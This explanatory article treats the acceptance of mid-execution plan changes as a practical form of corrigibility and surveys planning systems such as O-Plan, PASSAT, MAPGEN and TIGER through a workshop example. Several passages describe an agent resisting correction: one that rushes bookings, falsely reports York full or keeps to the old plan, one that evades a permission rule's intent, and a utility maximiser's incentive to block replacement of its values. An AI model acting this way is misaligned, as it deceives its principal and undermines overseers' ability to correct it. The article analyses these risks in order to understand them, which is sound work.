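# Accepting human changes to a plan during execution as a practical form of corrigibility

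## What it means to change a plan while it is being carried out

A corrigible artificial agent tolerates or helps correction by the people in charge of it, including shutdown, and does not resist or manipulate them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015), with a focus on future machines that match or exceed human general intelligence. A more ordinary version of the same situation arises whenever someone gives a machine a long job and tells it to do something different halfway through. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs work out sequences of actions, have dealt with that situation for decades, mostly without considering safety.

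A plan is a set of actions, with an order and dependencies, meant to get from a given starting state to a goal, which is the condition that should hold at the end. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before it can start) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). A dependency is a link from one action to a later one that needs its effects; planning researchers often call it a causal link. Two actions that merely happen to come one after the other can be swapped without harm, but if the earlier action in a dependency is dropped, the later one either cannot go ahead or does the wrong thing.

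### A workshop in Leeds

Suppose an organiser asks an agent to put on a one-day workshop in Leeds, and the agent draws up eight steps:

1. Reserve a hall in Leeds.
2. Confirm the speakers.
3. Book the speakers' trains (needs 1 and 2).
4. Order catering (needs 1).
5. Print badges (needs 2).
6. Publish the programme (needs 1 and 2).
7. Send invitations (needs 6).
8. Set up the registration desk (needs 5 and 7).

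The agent reserves the hall and confirms the speakers. Then the organiser writes: "make it York".

The message doesn't mention any steps, so the agent has to find the affected ones by following the dependencies forward from the hall. The trains, catering and programme depend directly on the hall. The invitations depend on the programme, and the registration desk depends on the invitations, so the change affects those too. Of the six remaining steps, only the badges are unaffected. Nothing links step 2 to step 1, so a planner, which can follow only the dependencies in its model, would treat the speakers as still confirmed. But they agreed to speak in Leeds, and one of them may have agreed because she lives there.

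The two finished steps raise a different difficulty, because deleting them from the list does not undo them. The venue is holding a date and the speakers have put it in their diaries. These are commitments, meaning things others now rely on because the agent promised, booked or announced them. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, give the example of a traveller who flies from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas and tells a friend there, who plans to come to the airport. If a cheaper fare then turns up, the traveller has to take the friend, any non-refundable ticket and any deadline in Los Angeles into account when choosing a new itinerary. Any itinerary that still allows the meeting would meet the commitment to the friend. If the organiser had written after step 7, the agent would have had a similar commitment to everyone on the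 invitation list.

There are two broad ways to go on from here. Plan repair alters the existing plan so that it works again, keeping what it can: the speakers and badges stay, and York replaces Leeds wherever Leeds occurs. Replanning makes a new plan from the current state without regard to the old one. It might produce nearly the same steps, or it might produce coaches instead of trains and a different running order. (Usage varies. Talamadupula and colleagues call the whole problem replanning and treat a fresh start as one version of it.)

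Either way, the agent must be able to plan after it has begun to act. In continual planning, the agent keeps revising its plan during execution as new information arrives. Brenner and Nebel (2009), in *Continual planning and acting in dynamic multiagent environments*, describe this as interleaving planning, execution and monitoring. They prefer "continual" to "continuous" because the planning stops and restarts. Their agents also deliberately postpone some decisions until they have gathered the information needed to make them. Myers (1999), in *CPEF*, had earlier described a planning and execution system whose users took part throughout and whose open-ended plans changed with new information and requirements.

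In mixed-initiative planning, a human and a program both propose, alter and constrain parts of one plan. *Change the Plan* (Behnke, Höller et al., 2016) describes the established scheme as a loop: the system shows the user a plan, the user objects to something, and the system modifies the plan and shows it again. NASA's MAPGEN, which planned the activities of the Mars rovers, is a mixed-initiative system, and *Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support* (Kambhampati and Talamadupula, 2015) classes its human operators' input as binding advice. *Help me make a dinner!* (Behnke, Leichtmann et al., 2017) borrows the term "directability" from research on human-machine teams for the quality such systems need, meaning that the operator can easily change the system's priorities and plans when conditions change. But in this loop the user typically corrects a plan that nobody has started, at a stage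 when York would have cost the organiser nothing.

### Who may change the plan, and what a change touches

A plan change is an instruction from the principal, given during execution, that alters the goal, constraints, method or order of the work, or stops it. The principal is the person or group entitled to direct and correct the agent, here the organiser. If one of the speakers writes to ask whether the event could move to York, the request is information that the agent might pass on, but the agent doesn't have to act on it.

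| Kind of change | What the organiser might write | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Add a goal | "Record the talks as well" | One more condition for the plan to meet |
| Revise a goal | "Make it York" | A condition, replaced by another |
| Retract a goal | "No need to feed people" | A condition, and the steps that served only that condition |
| Forbid a method | "Don't use that caterer" | The ways of reaching an unchanged goal |
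| Reorder | "Invitations before badges" | The sequence of steps |
| Pause | "Do nothing more until Monday" | The timing of the work |
| Stop | "Call it off" | The whole undertaking |

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of change for language-model agents working on websites: addition, revision and retraction. These definitions are slightly narrower than the everyday words. A revision, for example, corrects a request that was mistaken from the start, but the organiser who now says "make it York" may have been right to want Leeds last week. Zou and colleagues also designed their interruptions never to invalidate progress already made, whereas the change from Leeds to York does.

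Behnke and colleagues give the fullest catalogue of changes to method and order in *Change the Plan*. Users may ask to add, remove, replace or reorder actions, or to avoid some action entirely. They may also object to the reasoning behind a plan. In one example, a rover has one chemical kit that measures properties A and B of a rock and another that measures A and C. The goal is to know all three, so both kits have to run, and the planner happens to use the first kit's reading of A. A scientist suspects that the last sample contaminated the first kit's sensor for A and asks the planner not to rely on it. The new plan contains the same actions as the old one but takes the reading of A from the second kit. An agent that compared only the lists of actions would wrongly conclude that the scientist had not asked for a change.

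An instruction to stop can also be ambiguous, because the person may want to drop either the goal or just one way of achieving it. Allen and Ferguson (2002), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, built a prototype that untrained users worked with to plan the evacuation of a fictitious island before a hurricane. They point out that "Don't send the truck to Abyss" leaves the goal of evacuating the people of Abyss in place, so the planner should look for another way to fetch them. "Forget about the people at Abyss" removes the goal too. A planner that mistook the first instruction for the second would leave those people in the hurricane's path.

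"Make it York" is also ambiguous, because it could change the goal or only the method. Given a request of the form "this instead of that", Allen and Ferguson's system works out what the old plan must contain for the request to make sense, what to delete and what to add. It then checks whether the item to delete is part of the top-level objective. If it is, the system changes the objective and plans for the new one. If not, the system replaces the actions that involve the item and replans until the whole plan is coherent again. The organiser asked for a workshop in Leeds, so her message revises the goal. If she had asked for a workshop somewhere in Yorkshire and the agent had picked Leeds, the same message would have changed only the method. If every hall in York then turned out to be full, an agent with the broader goal could sensibly suggest Harrogate, whereas an agent whose goal specified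 York would have to go back and ask her what she wants.

### Failures in the world and changes of final values

Now suppose that nobody sends a message, but a burst pipe closes the hall in Leeds. This is a failure in the world, the usual subject of research on plan repair. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) describes plans that fail because outside events or other agents' actions leave a precondition unmet. For a planning algorithm, the burst pipe and the organiser's message are much the same. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues cover both causes in *Plan stability*. Either the world diverges from the conditions expected in the plan or the goals change, and in both cases a new plan has to replace the old one.

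Talamadupula and colleagues represent the original problem as a pair ⟨I, G⟩, an initial state and a set of goals, and the agent has a plan Π that solves it. When the problem becomes ⟨I′, G′⟩, the agent must find a plan Π′ that solves the new problem subject to a set of constraints ψ left by the old plan, including commitments. One solver can handle both the burst pipe and the organiser's message. After the burst pipe, I′ is a state without a usable hall and G′ is the same as G. After the message, I′ is the state the work had reached, G′ includes York, and ψ includes the agent's commitments to the Leeds venue and the speakers.

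The notation does not represent authority. A burst pipe has no authority over the agent, so the agent may work around it in any reasonable way, such as booking another hall in Leeds. If the agent also treated the organiser's message as an obstacle to holding the workshop in Leeds, good planning would mean getting round the organiser. The agent might rush the remaining bookings through before she writes again, or tell her that York is full when it is not. Even without malice, a planner could do this if it models her messages as events that break plans and has some action available that makes such events rarer. Telling her truthfully that York will cost twice as much is acceptable, because she needs that information to direct the work well.

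A plan change also differs from a change to the agent's final values, which are the things it pursues for their own sake rather than the goal of its current task. Theorists usually represent final values as a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number, and assume that the agent picks the actions with the highest expected U. Suppose the programmers meant to install a different function, U*. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent maximising U has, by default, an incentive to stop them from replacing U with U*, because a future in which it maximises U* scores badly under U.

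Whether that argument applies to "make it York" depends on how the agent is built. If its final value is to give the organiser what she asks for, the message doesn't change that value, and the agent now serves it by holding the workshop in York, though it might still gain by influencing what she asks for. If its designers built it to maximise the number of workshops held in Leeds, following the message would mean acting against its final value. Both agents could have produced the same eight-step plan. A classical planning program takes its goal as an input to a search and has no preference about which goal it receives next.

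### The 2015 statement of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they list four things this must include at least:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least to tell the programmers about the breakage.
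- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any new agents it creates must therefore be corrigible as well.

Each has a small-scale counterpart in the workshop. The agent drops Leeds when told to and does not invent a shortage of halls in York. If the organiser's messages stop getting through, it reports the fault instead of carrying on. If it has handed the catering to a second agent, that agent must also respond to the change so that the food is not sent to Leeds.

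For the narrower case of a shutdown button, the same paper sets out five requirements on a utility function. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, no incentive to prevent the press, no incentive to cause it, an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise an incentive to pursue its normal task. Nayebi (2026) still uses these five requirements as the definition. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reduce the idea to an agent that follows a human overseer's instructions and does not inappropriately influence the overseer.

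The 2015 statement applies only loosely to plan changes, because it is about correcting the system, while the organiser is correcting the task. Moving a workshop to York doesn't change the agent's code or, in most designs, its values. An agent could accept every change in the table above and still resist its programmers' attempts to retrain it.

### Two questions

The organiser's message therefore raises two questions. Can the agent rework the plan well? And does it have any reason to resist?

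An agent may be willing to accept a change of plan but bad at carrying it out, or the reverse. Soares and colleagues note that a simple agent can easily be made to shut down at the press of a button. They say problems of corrigibility emerge only once an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the button, or building agents that have no button. If an organiser moves her event from Leeds to York, a plain planning program will not resist, but it may give up the Leeds hall before it has found one in York, or change the hall and forget the trains. A more capable agent might see exactly how to rearrange everything and have some reason not to. If tickets to Leeds turn up on the organiser's bill a week later, she may not be able to tell whether the agent overlooked them or was deliberately keeping to the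 old plan.

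## How a human's change enters a planning system

A planner cannot search for a plan that satisfies "make it York" until the message has been translated into terms in its model, such as a new value for a variable, another constraint, or a task to add or drop. Allen and Ferguson's system translated such messages itself. In the systems described here, users mostly do this by choosing from menus, filling in forms or dragging an activity along a timeline, so there is little doubt about what the edit is. But the edit may not fit the rest of the plan, in which case the plan, the edit or the planner's model has to change.

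### One edit in O-Plan

In the 1990s researchers at the University of Edinburgh developed O-Plan, a planner that treats an unfinished plan as a set of constraints on how the plan could still turn out. For example, the constraint that speakers will travel by train rules out every version of the plan with coaches. Tate's *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan* describes the human and the software as adding or relaxing constraints on the same partial plans, each working on the parts it handles best. An agenda lists what remains to be settled, and either side can add an item for the other.

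Suppose the workshop were an O-Plan plan in which nobody had yet chosen a caterer. The organiser presses a button to intervene, which puts an entry on the agenda. When the software reaches that entry, it lists the open variables and their remaining possible values, and she restricts the caterer to one firm. Her choice sits in a provisional "what-if" layer, so she can abandon it and start again. Once she commits it, lower-level programs called constraint managers work out the consequences, such as by ruling out delivery times that the firm cannot offer. If they find an inconsistency, they report it to whoever made the change or put it on the agenda. They never make decisions themselves because, Tate explains, users can then keep a simple view of who is changing what.

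O-Plan's own decision-making components follow the same protocol as the human. Tate writes that neither is "in charge" as far as the architecture is concerned, although the priorities in a given installation can favour one of them. He also wanted people to grant authority explicitly, for example to plan one phase down to a certain level of detail or to execute a named part of a plan. O-Plan supported only a simple form of this.

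Because of this equal footing, O-Plan can return to options the organiser has excluded, which she might not expect. When she restricts the caterer to one firm, O-Plan keeps the other firms as an alternative, because a planner that discards options may miss the only workable plan. Drabble and Tate's *O-Plan Mixed Initiative Planning Capabilities and Protocols* lists eleven ways for users and planner to interact, and notes whether each removes possible plans or changes the order in which the planner tries them. Answering the planner's request to choose a method changes only the order. So if the organiser picks trains and the trains later prove impossible, the planner can go back to coaches without violating anything it has recorded. That is sensible if she merely preferred trains, but if she meant to rule out coaches, she needed to make a kind of change that removes possible plans.

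Drabble and Tate demonstrated several of these interactions with a scripted evacuation of Pacifica, a fictional island. The user chooses ground transport for the town of Abyss and picks the vehicle, then chooses helicopter transport for Barnacle but lets the planner pick the helicopter. For the third town, the user again chooses ground transport and switches vehicle selection to automatic. The planner could solve the problem alone, but it needed considerably fewer problem-solving cycles with the user's choices. The demonstration covered only one scenario, with good answers scripted for the user, so it is weak evidence of how much a real user would help.

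O-Plan explores many alternative plans and switches to another when one fails, and users easily lost track of which one they were editing. Users of an earlier planner, Nonlin, had the same trouble when planning the resupply of naval ships at sea. Nonlin's developers added a "jotter" that kept separate notes for each alternative, but users still had little say over when the software switched. O-Plan gave users no way to insist on working with a particular plan, so an organiser could make a clear edit to a plan that the software was about to leave.

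*Repairing Plans On-the-fly*, by Drabble, Dalton and Tate, uses two tables to handle changes to a plan already under way. One records each effect in the plan and the action that produces it. The other lists each fact that an action needs and the earlier actions that supply it. When an action fails or something unexpected happens, the software removes from the second table any action that can no longer supply the fact. If another action still supplies it, the software does nothing more. If none does, the software puts the entry on the agenda as an issue, and the planner looks for an action elsewhere in the plan that would supply the fact or adds new actions that do. The software ignores a failed effect that no later action needs.

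Drabble and colleagues tried this in a simulation of Pacifica. Engines and tyres failed, and new objectives arrived partway through, such as an extra group of evacuees to collect. The planner worked both kinds of change into the plan it was executing. This was only a demonstration, and Drabble and colleagues report no measurements apart from the size of the plans and the time taken to generate them. They also describe the algorithms in detail only for failures and outside events, so it is less clear how a new objective entered the tables.

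The European Space Agency commissioned a related system, Optimum-AIV, to plan the assembly and testing of spacecraft, and the Ariane 4 team used it to plan production of the rocket's equipment bays. Users repaired the plans themselves. Optimum-AIV recorded the reasons for a plan's structure, including users' earlier choices, and used this record to suggest alternative activities or constraints that a user might relax.

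### When the user is right and the model is wrong

An edit that conflicts with a planner's model may still be a good edit, because the model can be out of date or too strict. The designers of PASSAT, a planning system from the research institute SRI International, started from this idea. Their motivating use was planning special-forces missions, where they did not expect anyone to be able to write down all the relevant knowledge in advance. PASSAT has a library of templates, stored recipes that break a task into subtasks and list the conditions for using them. In *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, Myers, Jarvis and colleagues treat the templates as guidelines, so a user can override a constraint, drop a task or insert one that no template mentions.

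Suppose the organiser uses a template for one-day events that requires a hall with parking, and she has found a hall in York without any. PASSAT detects that the hall violates this constraint and flags the problem on an agenda. She can then tell the system to ignore the constraint. Myers and colleagues give three reasons why a user might do so: she may have more recent information than the system, she may know that the constraint is too strong for this case, or she may want to see what would happen without it. A planner that treated its model as final would reject the hall in all three cases, and it would be wrong in the first two.

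Users can also begin with a sketch, a loose collection of tasks that may be only partly specified and vary in detail. PASSAT tries to fit the sketch into a complete plan and offers the user the possible expansions. A sketch is invalid if the templates allow no legal way of completing it. Earlier sketching tools assumed that every sketch would be valid. *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2003) covers sketches that are invalid because a task violates the conditions for using it or because an action is extraneous. The software identifies the problem and suggests repairs, and the user chooses among them. For example, an organiser who asked for an evening reception in a hall that closes at five would get a list of possible changes rather than just a refusal.

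PASSAT treats standing advice more strictly. A user might tell it not to use more than three landing zones, or to keep every landing zone within a mile of the site where the hostages are. The system then restricts which planning operations it allows, both automated operations and the user's own edits. If an operation would violate the advice, PASSAT notifies the user and adds an item to the agenda. The user can relax the advice if no good plan satisfies it. So a commander who forgets the limit and adds a fourth landing zone finds out at once, and can decide whether she wants the old instruction or the new one.

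Myers and colleagues describe how PASSAT works but report no trial of it. A trial could show how often users override a constraint that was there for a good reason, which matters because the design depends on users being right more often than the templates are.

### Dragging activities through a rover's day

After NASA landed two rovers on Mars in January 2004, the operations team had to write a new plan for each rover every Martian day. The team on Earth had only about 19.5 hours to analyse the latest data, set the scientific objectives and prepare the commands. Scientists deliberately asked for more observations than a rover could fit in, so that none of its capacity went to waste. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how a member of staff called the tactical activity planner used the MAPGEN software to fit in as much science as possible within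 the limits on power, time and safety.

The software represents the start and end of each activity as a variable and the timing rules as bounds on the differences between them. If tᵢ and tⱼ are two such times, a typical constraint has the form

a ≤ tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ b.

With a network of constraints like this, the software can quickly calculate the earliest and latest values for each time in the plan that still allow a complete schedule. For example, suppose two ten-minute readings, A and B, must both fit between 10:00 and 12:00, with B starting at least 30 minutes after A starts. B can start no later than 11:50, so A can start no later than 11:20. If the current plan has A at 10:00 and B at 10:30, and the user drags A to 11:00, the software moves B to 11:30 to keep the plan valid. If she tries to drag A past 11:20, it stops at 11:20. Bresina and colleagues call this a constrained move.

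Whether the user can get past such a limit depends on where the constraint came from. Some constraints are part of the model, such as the flight rule against moving the arm while the rover is driving. Scientists add others each day, for example that certain atmospheric readings must be at least half an hour apart. Others are arbitrary choices by the planner. The flight rule says only that arm work and driving must not overlap, so the planner has to put one of them first, and it may have had no reason for the order it chose. An ordinary move keeps that order, so if the arm work comes first, dragging it later pushes the drive later too. For users who wanted to swap the two, the developers added a "super-move", which suspends the planner's arbitrary choices until the user has finished. The flight rule still applies during the move. It seems right that a human's edit should override a choice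 the planner could just as well have made the other way, but the software can identify those choices only if it records them.

MAPGEN also offered several degrees of automation. One command planned everything and produced plans with close to the optimal number of observations, but users rarely chose it. The tactical activity planner had to defend the plan at an approval meeting, and a plan built all at once was hard to explain. It could also be poor in ways that nobody had encoded in the model. Staff preferred to select a few observations for the software to add, or to pick one activity and suggest roughly when it should happen. They could then follow the plan as it grew, and they had a complete plan to show at almost any point. When the software changed a plan, it tried to stay close to the user's previous arrangement, because people found this less intrusive.

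Bresina and colleagues say the clearest lesson was that the software needed to explain itself better, especially when it could not do something. MAPGEN could produce a minimal set of constraints that could not all be satisfied together. Staff found this useful when editing constraints, but only the developers used it during planning, because the set could contain hundreds of constraints, too many to read under a deadline. The sets were long partly because of the mixed-initiative process. The user added an activity to a plan that the software had already ordered without that activity's constraints, so the conflict involved many of those earlier ordering decisions. The developers could typically make the explanation ten times shorter on examples from the mission by collapsing the inner details of activities and chains of familiar constraints, though some explanations were still long.

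Users also had no good way to express preferences. A scientist could require that a reading take place between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not ask for it "as near noon as possible". Users wanted to freeze part of a plan while the software repaired the rest. Sometimes they wanted to work for a while with a plan that broke a rule, but MAPGEN did not allow this because its calculations needed a consistent plan. The developers had designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never got the chance to build it.

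The next generation of NASA tools gave the user more control over the plan. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) draws on ninety days of observations of rover operations by specialists in human-computer interaction. It reports that users found it disconcerting when activities moved for no apparent reason, even when the software was correcting a violation. In Ensemble, the user has almost complete control and the planner acts as an adviser. The planner lists the violations in the plan and tries to explain them, but it repairs them only when the user selects "Fix Violations". It then marks every activity it has moved, and the user can undo the changes.

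This makes the human's edit easier to carry out but leaves more errors for people to catch. An Ensemble user can build a plan that breaks a flight rule and leave it uncorrected. This is tolerable on a Mars mission because scientists and engineers review the plan before anyone sends it, and staff then validate the command sequence separately. An agent that books halls and trains as it goes may have no such check before an edit takes effect.

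The evidence for MAPGEN comes from its use in operations. Aghevli and colleagues report that the rover planning tools, including MAPGEN, had helped produce nearly two thousand plans in over two years, and *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) describes MAPGEN as still in daily use. This is much more than a demonstration, but the lessons come from people observing a system they built, and there was no comparison mission without MAPGEN.

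MAPGEN's users were also editing the next day's plan, which the rover had not yet received. In 2017 field trials with fleets of underwater vehicles, a human coordinator changed tasks during the mission. That is closer to the organiser's situation, because some of the work is already finished or in progress when the edit arrives.

### Instructions given before the decision comes up

Approving every edit can take an organiser as much work as doing the task herself, so she can instead set rules in advance for the agent to apply as situations arise. In *Human Directability of Agents*, Myers and Morley (2001) base directability on policies that a supervisor sets to influence agents while they are executing their tasks. The two main kinds are adjustable autonomy, which determines how much an agent may decide without a human, and strategy preferences, which recommend how it should go about a task.

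*Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes agents that each have a library of stored plans and run through a repeating cycle. In each cycle, an agent collects new goals and events, finds the stored plans that apply, chooses among them and carries out a few steps. It has to decide whether to respond to a goal or event, which plan to use, and how to fill in details such as the vehicle or route. The agent makes all these decisions alone unless a policy requires otherwise.

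A permission requirement makes the agent ask before taking a certain class of action, for example abandoning a survey task with a priority above 3. A consultation requirement leaves a class of decisions to the supervisor, such as where to put staging bases. Either requirement can be limited to certain circumstances, such as when the agent is in radio contact, and the supervisor can change both kinds during the work. For the workshop, "ask me before you pay a deposit" would be a permission requirement and "let me choose the hall" a consultation requirement.

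The agent checks permission after it has ranked the applicable plans and picked one. If the supervisor refuses, it works down the list until it finds a permissible plan or runs out. The wording of a permission requirement therefore matters. The agents in Myers and Morley's prototype can abandon a task, postpone it or transfer it back to a coordinating agent, and these count as different actions. If a supervisor requires permission only for abandoning surveys and then refuses it, the agent may postpone the survey without asking. This would comply with her rule, even though she probably wanted the survey done.

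Supervisors use strategy preferences to guide how an agent carries out a task. In one of Myers and Morley's examples, agents should try contacting relief organisations for information before sending vehicles to towns on the west coast. In another, agents may use helicopters for surveys only in sectors that trucks are unlikely to reach for more than a week. These preferences rank plans the agent already has and can't add new ones. Myers and Morley were wary of letting supervisors define new behaviour at runtime, because a mistake could produce a dangerous capability.

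The prototype, called TIGER, simulates a hurricane in Central America, with agents controlling trucks and helicopters that gather information and respond to emergencies. It shows that the policies can run, but it was not used to measure whether supervisors got better results with them or how many interruptions a given set of permission requirements produced. Policies for the whole group of agents, such as keeping two trucks within fifteen miles of headquarters, were left for future work.

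### When two policies conflict

According to Myers and Morley, policies about autonomy cannot conflict with one another, but strategy preferences can, if one rule recommends a plan that another forbids. The 2001 prototype resolved such conflicts by following whichever of the supervisor's rules ranked higher.

Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, replaced this with a score. Their earlier theory had treated the rules as a filter that removes any plan violating one of them, so two contradictory rules could leave the agent with nothing to do. In the new version each rule q has a priority. For a possible plan p, let Q⁺ be the rules that p satisfies and Q⁻ the rules that it violates. The plan's ranking is

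GRanking(p) = Σ_{q∈Q⁺} priority(q) − Σ_{q∈Q⁻} priority(q),

and the agent prefers plans that score higher.

Suppose the organiser has three rules for choosing a hall: it must have a lift (priority 4), it should be near the station (3) and it should be cheap (2). One hall is cheap and near the station but has no lift, so it scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. Another has a lift but is expensive and out of town, so it scores 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. The agent prefers the first hall because the two weaker rules together outweigh the strongest one. That is reasonable if all three rules are preferences, but unacceptable if one of the speakers uses a wheelchair. With this scoring, a rule cannot be outweighed only if its priority is greater than the combined priorities of all the rules that might oppose it.

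Policies can also conflict with what the agent is already doing. Suppose the supervisor has told the agents to take on any medical emergency involving more than five people, and one occurs when every vehicle is busy. In Myers and Morley's example, the only option left is to ignore the emergency, and the filter rules that out too. The supervisor plainly expected someone to go, so Myers and Morley let the agent construct another option, which is to delay or end its current task, tidy up after it, and then take on the emergency.

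TIGER considers that option only if the current task is not nearly finished, the new task has at least as high a priority, and one of the supervisor's rules recommends the combined plan. The developers fixed these conditions in advance. Myers and Morley discuss asking the supervisor each time, which would be flexible but might burden her with constant questions. They intended to move to policies that settle routine cases and refer the rest to her. In the version they built, a supervisor's rule may fail to interrupt a task because the software estimates it is almost done, even if she would have been happy to drop it.

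All of this depends on the agent noticing the conflict when it chooses a plan. "Hire the cheapest hall" and "serve a hot lunch" conflict only if the cheapest hall has no kitchen. An agent with TIGER's checks would book that hall and discover the problem when it came to order the food. Myers and Morley call such conflicts indirect and leave them aside, because predicting how plans will interfere with one another was still an open research problem.

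## Repairing the plan or making a new one

Once the planner's goal specifies York, the plan for Leeds no longer meets that goal. Repair and replanning can both give the organiser a good workshop in York, but a new plan may also change details unrelated to the city.

### How a repair works

Repair algorithms vary, but most follow roughly this procedure:

1. Find the steps that the change could affect.
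2. Remove the ones that no longer work.
3. Search for steps to fill the gaps, leaving the rest of the plan alone.
4. Check the new plan. If it fails, remove more of the old plan and search again.

For the workshop, every unfinished step except the badges depends on the hall, directly or indirectly. Counting the hall itself, six of the eight steps need checking. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calls this set the validation footprint. It is an upper limit on the damage, because a step that needs checking may turn out to be fine, such as setting up a registration desk, which is the same job in York as in Leeds.

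Most steps have a smaller footprint than the hall. Let n be the number of steps, and let R be the number of ordered pairs in which the later step depends on the earlier one, directly or through other steps. If one step breaks at random, the average footprint is

1 + R/n.

In the workshop plan, five steps depend on the hall, five on the speakers, two on the programme, and one each on the badges and the invitations. So R is 14 and the average is 1 + 14/8 = 2.75. The average would be 1 if no step depended on any other, and 4.5 if the eight steps formed a single chain. Changing the city therefore affects more than twice as many steps as a random failure would. This may be typical of the changes people ask for. An organiser is more likely to reconsider the venue or the date than the badges, and she settles the venue and date early because so much else depends on them.

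The planner then removes the steps that cannot work as they stand: the Leeds trains, the Leeds catering and the programme with the Leeds address. The agent has already reserved the hall, so the planner can only add a step to counteract the reservation, such as cancelling it.

The planner fills the gaps by searching for actions that supply the missing conditions, so it adds a reservation in York and trains to York. It leaves the badges, invitations and desk alone unless the search fails. If York has no hall free on that date, the planner has to discard more of the old plan, perhaps including the date the speakers agreed to. If the repair keeps widening, it eventually becomes a replan.

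Finally, because a repair can cause new failures, the planner steps through the new plan from the current state to confirm that every precondition holds and that the plan reaches the goal. For example, if the York hall closes at four, the last talk no longer fits.

Repairing a plan doesn't always take less computation than starting again, even though much of the plan already exists. Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995, as Tewari recounts, that in the worst case reusing a plan is as hard as planning from scratch, and that modifying it conservatively, by keeping as much of it as possible, can be strictly harder. Nobody knows in advance which parts of the old plan belong in a solution, so a conservative planner may have to rule out many combinations of parts before it can settle on one. The workshop problem is far easier than the worst case, but the proof means that repair can be faster only on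 particular kinds of problem, so whether it is faster has to be tested by experiment.

### Plan distance

Fox and colleagues ran such experiments in 2006. They compared planning from scratch with a repair method built on an existing planner called LPG, and they found that repair preserved more of the old plan and could also produce the new one more efficiently. To measure preservation they used plan distance, the number of actions found in only one of the two plans. For an old plan π and a new plan π′,

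D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|,

where π \ π′ means the actions in π that are missing from π′. A small distance means a stable plan.

When the organiser writes, six actions in the workshop plan remain. A repair could replace the trains, catering and programme with York versions, which removes three actions and adds three. It would also add "cancel Leeds" and "reserve York", for a distance of 8. A new plan might also have eight actions but share only the badges with the old one. It would remove five old actions and add seven, for a distance of 12.

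These figures depend on how the planner describes its actions. The count of 8 treats "send invitations" as the same action before and after the move. If the model contains "send invitations to Leeds" and "set up the desk in Leeds", the repair has to replace those as well, and its distance rises to 12, the same as the fresh plan's. The measure ignores order, so putting the invitations before the badges gives a distance of zero. It also counts every action equally, so reprinting a badge adds as much as cancelling a hall, even if someone has already turned down another booking for that hall.

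Tewari quotes figures from one of Fox and colleagues' test domains, DriverLog-Time, in which drivers and trucks make deliveries. Repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, whereas replanning changed 66.0%. These actions are due soonest, so people have probably already prepared for them. Tewari also reports that as little as 15–20% of an original plan survived replanning, and that repair's advantage grew with problem size. The last result makes sense if the work needed for a repair depends mainly on the damaged part, since a new plan has to cover everything.

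Replanning changes so much because an ordinary planner doesn't favour the old plan over an equally good alternative. If two caterers in York cost the same, the planner may pick either, even if the organiser has already agreed a menu with one of them.

LPG-based repair tends to stay near the old plan but does not guarantee the closest possible one. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, guarantee this by translating the repair into an ordinary planning problem in which a plan's cost equals its distance from the old plan. Reusing an action from the old plan costs nothing, and each new or extra action costs 1. Once the new plan is complete, the planner must add a dummy "give up" action, which also costs 1, for each old action it left out. For the workshop, the York repair would use five new actions and give up three old ones, for a total cost of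 8.

Any planner that finds an optimal plan for the translated problem will therefore find the plan closest to the original. A planner that settles for a good enough plan can use the same translation, but its plan may not be the closest one. Saetti and Scala report that this approach worked better than replanning from scratch in many cases and was competitive with LPG-adapt, the repair version of LPG.

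The closest plan may not be the one the organiser wants. A goal of "a workshop in York" doesn't require cancelling the Leeds hall. Cancelling it would add 1 to the distance, so the planner would leave that step out and finish with a distance of 7, and the organiser would be paying for two halls. To prevent this, someone has to include the cancellation in the goal or the constraints, along with anything else the agent has promised other people.

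One could instead measure changes to the world. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, count the facts that differ between the state before the plan starts and the state after it ends. In their example, a truck can deliver two packages by either of two equally short plans. The plan that returns the truck to its starting point scores 4, and the plan that leaves it elsewhere scores 6. Their measure doesn't require an old plan. But it would handle the Leeds hall correctly only if the count started before the agent booked it. If the count started when the organiser's message arrived, cancelling the booking would count as disruption.

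### Three definitions of repair

Hierarchical planners break a task into smaller tasks until only actions remain, using stored methods much like PASSAT's templates. This produces a tree with the whole task at the top and the actions at the bottom. Repair algorithms can use the tree to decide how much to replace. They might start with the small task that contains a broken action, and move up to the larger task above it if that doesn't work. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* shows that three algorithms, REWRITE, SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER, each use a different definition of repair.

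REWRITE creates a new planning problem in which the plan must begin with exactly the actions already carried out. It treats the disturbance as an extra effect of the last of those actions. The stored methods must be able to produce the whole sequence from the start, including the part already executed. Beyond these requirements, REWRITE does not favor plans close to the old one.

SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER allow a failed task to start again. Suppose the agent secures a hall by reserving it and then paying a deposit, and the burst pipe closes the Leeds hall between these two steps. Both algorithms could reserve a second hall and pay for that one. REWRITE would find no solution if no stored method reserves two halls for one event.

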